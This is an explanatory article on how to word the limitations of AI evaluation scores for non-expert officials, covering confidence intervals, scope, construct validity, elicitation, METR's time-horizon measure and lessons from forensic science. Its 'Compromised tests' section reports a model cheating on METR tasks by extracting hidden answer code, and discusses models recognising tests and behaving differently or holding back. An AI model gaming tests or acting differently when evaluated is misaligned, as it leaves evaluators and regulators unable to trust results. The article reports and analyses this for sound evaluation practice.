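# How to word the limitations of AI evaluation results for non-expert decision-makers

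## What a limitation statement is and who reads it

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks, mark its output and report the marks as a number. Other people use that number to decide whether to restrict, buy or release the system. Most of them did not run the test and could not check it. They depend on the limitation statement, the part of the report that explains what the number does not show and how wrong it could be. The statement succeeds only if a reader without training in AI testing draws the right conclusion from it.

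### From tasks to a score

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the pattern that most evaluations follow. The evaluator is whoever tests the system and reports the result. This can be the system's developer, an outside firm, a government institute or an academic group. The evaluator chooses tasks that bear on the system's purpose, each consisting of separate questions or problems. A scoring rule turns every attempt into a mark, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The evaluator then combines the marks into a score, which is one or a few figures, such as the percentage correct.

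A reader of an evaluation score cannot see the choices behind it. The score belongs to one version of a model under one set of settings. It can also depend on which company hosts the model. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network of government AI institutes, warns that the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities from one provider to the next. The evaluator may score answers with an answer key or have another AI model grade free text. The evaluator also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance, for instance by rewording the instructions or letting the model reason for longer. Too little elicitation makes the score too low, but tuning the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score risks making it too high.

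Suppose a system answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. These figures come from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). The post doesn't specify the subject of the questions, so suppose they are about housing benefit and a ministry wants to put the system on its website to answer claimants.

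### Who acts on the score

The official who signs that contract is a decision-maker, meaning a person without training in AI testing who acts on the result. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, names technical staff as the main audience but includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement. IDinsight, a development research organisation, reports that officials at a roundtable during the 2026 AI for Good summit were asking what criteria they should use to judge the systems they procure.

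A regulator or security official instead reads scores to judge a danger. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks how fast AI models improve at cyberattacks so that governments can prepare. A score that is too low harms that work most, while the ministry is harmed more by one that is too high. The same caveat can alarm one reader and hardly matter to the other, which is a reason to write it for a particular decision.

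Less is known about boards that approve a release. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence, from interviews with 19 people in the United States in September 2024. They included engineers, researchers, policy staff, a nurse and a venture capitalist, but none took part as a board member. According to the interviews, a poor benchmark score could stop a model from going into use, but a good one was not enough to secure its release. One software developer had never seen a benchmark decide a launch either way. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to rank models, but those in product and policy work doubted that a score could show a model to be good enough, which is what a board has to decide.

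Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy actors for *Evaluation Cards*. Every policy interviewee raised the need for clear takeaways, because officials also have little time to piece technical details together. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which leaders must translate abstract scores into the setting they run, without evidence of where the risks lie there. They are promoting a testing programme meant to fill that gap, so they have an interest in the complaint, but Hardy's interviewees described much the same gap.

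### Disclaimers and hedges

A limitation statement is made up of individual caveats. Many of them concern scope, which means the tasks, users, languages, settings and model version to which a result applies. UK AISI wrote a good one about its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, on simulated computer networks. The networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. This made them easier targets than many real networks, so the institute wrote that "we cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Readers learn the cause of the possible error, its direction and the conclusion to avoid. They don't learn its size, which a test without a defended network could hardly measure.

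A disclaimer is a general warning that stays the same whatever the result, such as "AI can make mistakes". Evaluators use disclaimers too. For example, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* includes a footnote stating that the naming of commercial systems "does not imply recommendation or endorsement". This is a sensible notice for a government body to print, and it would be the same whatever the models scored.

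A writer can check this quickly by asking whether the warning would still fit if the result were reversed. UK AISI's caveat would no longer fit if the model had failed on the undefended networks. The lack of defenders would then hardly matter, because a model that cannot break into an easy target is unlikely to break into a hard one.

A hedge softens a sentence without giving a reason. In another post, on the pace of progress in cyberattacks, UK AISI called evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact" before turning to the growing risk in the same sentence. Readers cannot tell from this whether the tests overstate or understate how dangerous the models are. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, CAISI similarly cautioned in a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". Howard Lutnick,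 the US Secretary of Commerce, said the same report was "clear that American AI dominates". A better caveat might not have changed his statement, but this one gave him no specific limitation to mention.

Hedges are often true. What they lack is the next sentence, the one with the reason in it.

### What the interval around 83 leaves out

A confidence interval is only part of a limitation statement, though it is informative enough to be mistaken for the whole. For a score of 83 out of 100, ISED gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

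The interval accounts for chance in the selection of questions. The hundred questions are a sample of all the housing-benefit questions that someone might have written, and a different hundred would have been a little easier or harder. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, with new questions and a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value, meaning the share that the system would get right across all questions of that kind.

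ISED describes the interval more loosely, as the range of scores to expect if the test were repeated with similar questions. That somewhat overstates what the interval covers, because the second score also varies by chance and would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six. The difference matters little to the ministry, because on either reading the system gets somewhere between three-quarters and nine-tenths of such questions right.

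The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of 0.83 × 0.17 / 100, or about 3.8 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either side of 83% gives a range of 76% to 90%. ISED's figures of 74% and 89% match the Wilson formula, a common refinement that pulls the range towards 50% when the sample is small, so 74 is further from 83 than 89 is. The same formula gives a range of 79% to 92% for a rival system with 87 correct answers. The two ranges overlap heavily, so a buyer who prefers the rival for its four extra points may be choosing it because of a chance difference.

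All this assumes that the hundred questions represent a wider pool of similar questions. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy across that wider pool, and the two need intervals of different widths. Readers therefore need the evaluator to specify which accuracy an interval describes.

The interval covers only the error that comes from which questions were drawn, so testing more questions narrows it without correcting other errors. Suppose an automated grader marked five wrong answers as right, and the system really answered 78 of the 100 questions correctly. The interval of 74% to 89% still includes the true figure of 78%. If the evaluator then tests 1,000 questions with the same lenient grader and the score is still 83%, the interval shrinks to between 81% and 85%, which excludes 78%.

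An overall score can also hide large differences in error rates between groups. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Even a very narrow interval around the 90% would not have revealed this difference.

Construct validity means whether a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), reduces the matter to three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do they match? Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that AI companies use to support claims about "reasoning" in general. In the housing-benefit example, 83 correct answers support the claim that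 the system answers questions like these correctly about four times in five. They do not show that it understands housing law, or that it would notice when a claimant has left out the fact that decides the case. An interval around the score does not cover this gap, so the evaluator has to explain it in words.

### Warnings about answers and warnings about scores

"Answers may be wrong" is a warning to users about a system's outputs, while "This score may mislead" is a warning about a test result for the person deciding whether to adopt the system. Evaluators and buyers easily confuse the two, since both sound like modesty about AI. But the warning to users on the ministry's website should be based on the test, so it should also reflect the test's limitations.

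Suppose the ministry starts with "Answers may be wrong", which would be just as true of a system that failed once in a thousand questions. With the test result in hand it can write that the assistant got 17 of 100 housing-benefit questions wrong. That is better, but the limitation statement in the evaluator's report reads:

> Ministry staff wrote the questions, in English. We did not test questions written by claimants. An automated grader marked the answers. Staff checked all 100 and found that it had passed five wrong answers.

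The notice therefore has to leave out the figure of 17 and any suggestion that it describes the answers claimants will get. Based on both documents, the notice could read something like: "In a test with questions written by our staff, about one answer in five was wrong. We have not tested the assistant on questions from the public. Check with an adviser before you act on an answer." Each caveat about the score has changed the warning about the answers. Without those changes, the number on the website would have the fault that Schwartz and Waters find in bare figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" (the share of outputs in which a system makes things up), which rarely come with any indication of 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions.

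### Two questions of evidence

Different kinds of evidence can support a warning. The ministry's notice rests partly on a measured rate and partly on the fact that nobody tested claimants' questions. Other warnings rest on recorded cases or expert judgement. Readers who know what evidence supports a warning can decide how much weight to give it.

An evaluator's confidence that readers will understand a limitation statement is weak evidence that they will. Somebody has to show the wording to people like those who will act on it and find out what they conclude. The warning "95% confidence interval, 74% to 89%" may be correct and still leave a minister believing that the system is at least 74% accurate when the public uses it. Being understood is not enough either, since everyone understands "answers may be wrong" but almost nobody can use it.

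Reuel and colleagues' work on Evaluation Cards shows how little evidence there is about the limitations of benchmarks and how well readers understand warnings about them. The tool collects published AI test results and gives regulators and other non-technical readers a plain-language summary of each benchmark, with three fixed entries: "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". When Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 pieces of documentation, the median benchmark had 10.7% of them, equivalent to three of the 28. Whoever writes the "Main caveat" for such a benchmark has little published evidence to use. The interviewees were generally positive about the tool, but the researchers still list systematic usability testing as future work. Climate scientists, doctors, forensic scientists and intelligence analysts have tested their own warnings on readers for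 much longer, so much of the usable evidence on how readers understand warnings comes from their fields, though readers of AI test results may behave differently.

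## Kinds of limitation and how each changes the conclusion

A caveat should tell readers how to adjust a number or limit its use. They may need to widen it into a range, treat it as a minimum or a maximum, apply it to fewer cases, or stop using it to support a particular claim. Five kinds of limitation are common in AI testing, and they require different corrections.

| Limitation | Effect on the result | Can the evaluator estimate its size? | Words that carry it |
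|---|---|---|---|
| Too few test items | Too high or too low | Yes, from the number of items | "between"; "cannot be ranked"; "at most", after a test with no failures |
| Narrow scope | Unknown; too high if the untested cases are harder | Only by testing those cases | "only for" |
| Doubtful construct validity | The number may be right but support a weaker claim | Sometimes, by comparison with real work | "cannot be read as" |
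| Weak elicitation | Too low | Partly, by trying harder | "at least" |
| Compromised test | Too high after leaks or cheating; either way if the model recognises the test | Sometimes, with fresh questions or a second scoring | "at most"; "cannot be read as" |

### Too few test items

In the housing-benefit example, one system answered 83 of 100 questions correctly and a rival answered 87. Their confidence intervals overlap, but the rival may still be better. Both systems answered the same questions, so an evaluator can compare them question by question, which is a more sensitive test than checking whether the intervals overlap.

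Only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. The best case for the rival is that it got everything right that the first system did, plus four more. If the two systems were equally good, each of those four questions would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, or one in eight. Statisticians call this figure a p-value and usually want it below 0.05 before they rule out chance. Any other pattern of answers weakens the rival's case. For example, if the first system got one question right that the rival missed, the rival leads by five questions to one and p rises to 0.22.

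The two systems therefore cannot be ranked on this test, though one may still be better than the other. If the rival scored 870 to the other system's 830 on a 1,000-question test, the same comparison would put the rival ahead no matter how many questions both systems got wrong. A buyer who cares about a four-point difference can therefore ask for a longer test.

The rival answered more of the hundred test questions correctly, so it leads in what NIST calls "benchmark accuracy". It may not lead in "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider pool of questions. In its analysis of GPQA, the set of science questions, NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The ministry needs generalized accuracy because claimants will ask questions that are not in the test.

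Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer the same question differently on each run. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they answered individual questions more consistently on the set that used simple tables than on the set about logical fallacies. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that consistency matters to a buyer because the owner of a system that always fails on the same tasks can keep those tasks away from it, which isn't possible if the failures change from run to run.

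Small tests can also mislead when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the ministry asks its assistant 60 questions from people facing eviction and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 5%, the chance of getting 60 safe answers would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. The "rule of three" is a quick way to estimate this limit when a test finds no failures, by dividing three by the number of attempts.

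The report should say "no failures in 60 attempts, so the failure rate is at most about 5%". For a service that answers 10,000 such questions a year, a 5% failure rate would mean 500 dangerous answers. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 attempts without a failure. Each attempt also has to use a different question of the kind that claimants ask, because 60 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 60 different questions.

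### "No difference found" and "no difference"

Small numbers also limit comparisons between groups of people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four of the 77 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%).

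The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting beginners' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. It therefore doesn't prove that AI gives beginners no help, though an official could easily read it that way.

The trial was large enough for the success rates the researchers expected, about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

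Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was added because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison registered in advance. Still, a regulator can use its upper end to say that, for these models and these beginners, AI probably multiplied success on a typical task by at most about 2.6. For the main result, a fair sentence would be "The trial found no difference, but it was too small to rule out that AI doubles a beginner's chance of success."

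### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes one of the most quoted measures in the field, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. All five kinds of limitation affect it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of self-contained tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve on which the model's chance of success, p, falls as the human time for the task, t, rises:

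p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The value of β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR reported a horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom. In a January 2026 note for METR on how people misread the measure, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, complained that many overstate its precision. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to struggle with the same tasks, but Kwa saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

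The interval is so wide mainly because the set contained few long tasks. METR (2026) then raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Claude Mythos Preview did so well that METR reported its horizon as "at least 16 hours". This wording is appropriate because the set had too few harder tasks to show where the model starts to fail.

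METR's interval reflects which tasks happened to be in the set, but leaves out errors in the human times and the choice of curve, both of which probably make the horizons too long. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the human times probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the longest time estimates are the most likely to be too high. The correction for these errors might be around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

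Most of these alternatives stayed inside the published intervals, which were very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. A careful statement would give that range and add that METR's other reasonable methods mostly produced figures below 12 hours.

### Narrow scope

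Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa reports that when METR applied the same method elsewhere, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times lower. That reduction would cut a horizon of about five hours to between three and seven minutes. More testing on software tasks would not have revealed this difference.

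The limitation does not always make the result too high, because an untested use could be easier than the test. But evaluators often choose tasks that they can mark automatically, and open-ended work is harder to mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which adds more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

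Even within software, success does not always fall as tasks get longer. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks that each have a price. The price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, but OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why.

The wording for this limitation is "only for" followed by the cases the evaluator tested, as in "This figure is only for self-contained software tasks." If the evaluator also tested another area and found a large drop, the statement should include that result. A minister who reads "five hours on software tasks, minutes on tasks that involve using a screen" will not assume that the model can take over office work in general.

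### Doubtful construct validity

An AI model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Readers often interpret a five-hour time horizon to mean that the model can work alone for five hours, but models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

They also take it to mean that they can hand the model any task that would take a person less than five hours. Kwa's note gives several reasons why they cannot. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences or people cannot easily check the work. The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. The same March analysis that puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon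 with its present tasks. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, which matches the rule of three for a 1% failure rate.

The user also can't tell in advance which tasks the model will fail. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who delegates such a task therefore has to spend time checking the result. Kwa adds that a better model may need fewer human interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer. Researchers at Princeton University write that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that works alone.

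The human times also come from people who were new to the task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project would usually need less time, so a model that completes the task would replace less than two hours of that person's work.

Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Difficulty hardly changed among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

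Critics disagree about how much of the measure is sound. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of people, and concludes that it is hard to find anything of substance in the results. That conclusion is too strong. Kwa argues that the horizons span several orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error in any one of them barely affects the long-run trend. This supports the claim Kwa most wants to defend, that models are improving quickly on software and research tasks, but it gives little support to claims about ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that models complete much shorter tasks in real research at OpenAI and Google than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

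An evaluator can partly measure this gap by recording how long people spend instructing a model, waiting for it and correcting its work. Without such records, the evaluator should state which conclusion would be mistaken: "A five-hour horizon does not justify delegating five-hour tasks."

### Weak elicitation

METR adjusts its tools and settings on a small group of tasks before running the main test on a separate group, so that poor elicitation doesn't make the score too low. It also checks that the model's token limit was high enough.

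Evaluators can estimate part of the shortfall by giving the model more time, tools or attempts and reporting how far the score rises. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is a minimum. Evaluators cannot estimate how much a better, untried method would add.

In Hong's trial, how much the models helped depended partly on the people using them. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. In molecular cloning, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. People who used AI more did not do better in the cell culture task, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. But the researchers think that more proficient beginners might have achieved more, and warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The limit of 2.6 times therefore needs the words "for these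 models and these beginners", because a regulator worried about skilled users or newer models cannot rely on it.

"At least" is a safe way to report a score limited by weak elicitation only if no other known error pushes the score up. In the housing-benefit test, better instructions might have raised the score of 83%. But the automated grader had also passed five wrong answers, so "at least 83%" would be false.

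### Compromised tests

If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling the answers, which makes the result too high. For this reason, NIST's evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, prevents developers from accessing its test data, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

Comparing results on public and private questions gives some idea of how much leaked questions affect a score. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Removing them changed the time horizons of most models by no more than 5 to 10%, but cut that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that this drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result. Nearly all of it came from a few optimisation problems, a type of task at which this model is especially good. Although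 the drop looks like the effect of a leak, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

Cheating during the test is harder to correct for. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

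METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is nearly six years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. The first figure may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. The last credits the model with work it did not do. None of the intervals includes the uncertainty about which rule to use, so a report that gave only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would leave out the largest source of doubt.

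METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. An accurate summary would say that the result "cannot be read as a measurement of the model's time horizon" and then give the evidence the evaluator used instead.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in normal use, which makes it look safer than it is, or hold back on a test of dangerous abilities, which makes it look less capable than it is. Evaluators cannot reliably calculate the size of this effect from the score. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might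 have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour in a test the model may have recognised is therefore not evidence that it will behave the same way in use.

### Which caveats to include

Kwa's note contains far more limitations than a minister could use. The writer can choose among them by supposing that each caveat is true, adjusting the result as far as the caveat could plausibly move it, and checking whether the decision would change.

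Kwa notes that a different way of averaging the human times would increase them by about 25%, which might raise a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes to about six hours. The interval already runs from 2 to 20 hours, so hardly any decision will depend on this difference, and it can go in a technical annex. But if a department wants the model to fill in forms on a screen, the drop from hours to minutes in the horizon on such tasks reverses the decision, so that caveat belongs beside the number.

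How much a limitation matters depends on the decision as well as the test. Suppose the rival system with 87 correct answers costs the same as the one with 83 and has no other drawbacks. The ministry may as well choose it, even though the difference could be due to chance. If it costs twice as much, the ministry could save a lot of money by knowing that the difference may be due to chance.

Caveats about who controlled the report can pass the test too. METR opened its account of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information. A regulator relying on the report as an independent check needs to know this before reading the figures.

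Suppose the ministry will adopt its assistant only if at least 80% of the answers are right. Correcting the grader's five errors lowers the score from 83% to 78%, so the assistant no longer meets the standard. If the standard is 70%, the grader's errors don't change the decision, but the lack of questions written by claimants still could. Nobody has measured how much worse the assistant does on those questions, but the evaluator can state how large a drop would change the decision: "If accuracy on claimants' own questions is more than eight points lower, the assistant does not meet your standard."

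## Whether a warning needs measured evidence or can rest on experience

Suppose the ministry lets advisers in one benefits office try its assistant on claimants' questions. After a month, one adviser reports that it "often gets joint tenancies wrong", but she has not kept count. The evaluator has to decide whether to include her remark in the limitation statement and, if so, whether to keep the word "often".

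The argument for measuring first starts from the premise that a warning is a claim about the world, and people change their decisions because of it. Someone who has only experience knows about some failures but not the number of attempts. Which failures she notices depends on memory and selection, and a new version of the model can make all of them out of date. She therefore doesn't know the failure rate and should not word a warning as if she did. This is a reason to avoid the word "often", but she can still warn people about joint tenancies. The argument doesn't justify requiring measurements before any warning at all.

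### Where experience goes wrong

If the ministry tells the public that its assistant often gets joint tenancies wrong, people who share a home will queue for an adviser instead. If the claim is false, they will have waited unnecessarily. The warning is specific enough to be false, unlike a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes", which is only a courtesy and doesn't commit the ministry to any particular claim.

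The adviser remembers about 12 wrong answers. That is 12% if she saw 100 answers about joint tenancies, but about one in 800 if the office handled 10,000, and her memory of the failures is the same in both cases.

Knowing the number of attempts does not help if most failures never come to light. Fingerprint evidence is a well-known example. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, describes testimony by a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases. That figure counted only the one mistake the FBI knew about. Later studies by the FBI's own laboratory found error rates of roughly one in several hundred, which is tens of thousands of times higher. Examiners could not have noticed this from their casework, because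 they seldom find out who really left a print.

A claimant who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong. The adviser hears only about errors that somebody noticed, which would make her estimate of the error rate too low, but she also remembers the striking ones best, which would make it too high. Nobody can tell from her account which effect is larger.

Measurements go out of date too, which weakens the premise about new versions. But the evaluator can repeat a test on the new version in an afternoon, while the adviser needs another month of seeing claimants. Until someone repeats the test, an adviser who has used the current version may know more about it than someone who has only read a report on the previous one.

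### Warnings that need no rate

A single recorded failure proves that failure is possible. If the assistant has told one joint tenant that she cannot claim when she can, the evaluator may report this without first measuring how often it happens. Such a report is most useful when readers believe that the failure cannot happen. According to PCAST, forensic examiners have told courts that their error rate was "zero", and one known mistake refutes that. But one mistake doesn't show whether the error rate is one in 11 million cases or one in several hundred. Proof that an error is possible adds little for ordinary errors, which most readers already expect.

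A new system may have no recorded failures. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) borrow a solution from the study of risks such as nuclear accidents. They advise listing credible harms that have never occurred, so that evaluators don't overlook rare but severe ones. When evaluators then judge how likely a harm is, they can give a range instead of a single figure. In the paper's example, the chance that a model gives inaccurate information is "between 25% and 50%" instead of 40%, which means the evaluator believes it is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than getting heads in one. The paper also recommends stating whether the knowledge behind the range is strong, moderate or weak.

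A range based on experience is compatible with the argument for measurement as long as the reader knows that the range is a belief. Because "25% to 50%" looks exactly like a confidence interval, a writer who gives such a range should first say whose belief it is, as in "Our two testers believe that between a quarter and a half of the answers will be inaccurate, but they have only weak evidence."

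### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Some experts often make correct judgements that they can't explain. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement fails, while Gary Klein studied people who make good decisions under pressure. When they examined their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the environment provides regular cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

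Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could recognise infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not describe how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not meet both conditions. Those in a well-known study did no better than untrained newspaper readers, because the events were too complex to predict. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

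An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could predict how each would do. He continued to feel certain even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

An engineer who runs the code that a model writes finds out within seconds whether it works, and after a few thousand attempts may well have a good sense of which programs will fail. The adviser can learn in a similar way if she looks up each answer in the regulations. If she passes answers on and hears about mistakes months later, when a claimant appeals, she has little chance to learn. Nobody gets quick feedback on how a new model will affect the public over the next few years, so even an experienced tester's hunch about that deserves much less weight.

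Skill also tends to be narrower than a job title suggests. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors, who may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An adviser who recognises a wrong answer about joint tenancies may have no special ability to predict whether claimants will act on it.

Even the nurses' skill is in recognising a sick infant, which is different from knowing what share of infants are sick. Similarly, a good adviser can give a very useful instruction, such as "check answers that mention a shared tenancy", and still misjudge how many of those answers are wrong. The evaluator can test the adviser's judgement with little effort by asking her to mark which of 40 answers she thinks are wrong, then looking up which ones are. If she does well, the evaluator can report that too.

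### The dispute in forensic science

Forensic scientists and their critics have argued about the same question for years. PCAST examined methods in which an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or the scratches on a bullet, with a sample from a suspect. When such a method depends on the examiner's judgement, the council asks for "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners many samples whose true source only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. PCAST considers an examiner's statement that two samples are similar "scientifically meaningless" without an estimate of accuracy. The council says that experience, certificates and agreement among colleagues cannot replace that estimate, and points out that pseudosciences have professional bodies and codes of ethics too.

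Fingerprint comparison and the analysis of simple DNA samples met the standard. The council found no supporting studies for bite marks, for linking a shoe print to one particular shoe, or for comparing hairs under a microscope. In 2002 the FBI used DNA tests to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched in real cases, and in 11% of the matches the hairs came from different people.

The National District Attorneys Association (2016) objected that the working group had no forensic scientists and that its chair sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which campaigns against wrongful convictions. This is a fair reason to read the report critically, but the error rates are still missing. The FBI (2016) made a stronger objection, that PCAST never specified how many black-box studies are enough. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison, for which the association counted two such studies, but not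 firearms analysis, for which PCAST found only one that was well designed. It is reasonable to want a result reproduced, but a rule that two studies are enough and one is too few is only a convention.

Other critics doubted that error rates were the right measure. Evett and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, objected to treating the scientist as a black box and using error rates to weigh the evidence. The US Department of Justice argued in a 2021 press release, *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors*, that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners or cases. The department is right that an average can mislead about a particular case, but the remedy is to state which cases the average covers, because without the average the reader has only the expert's confidence to go by.

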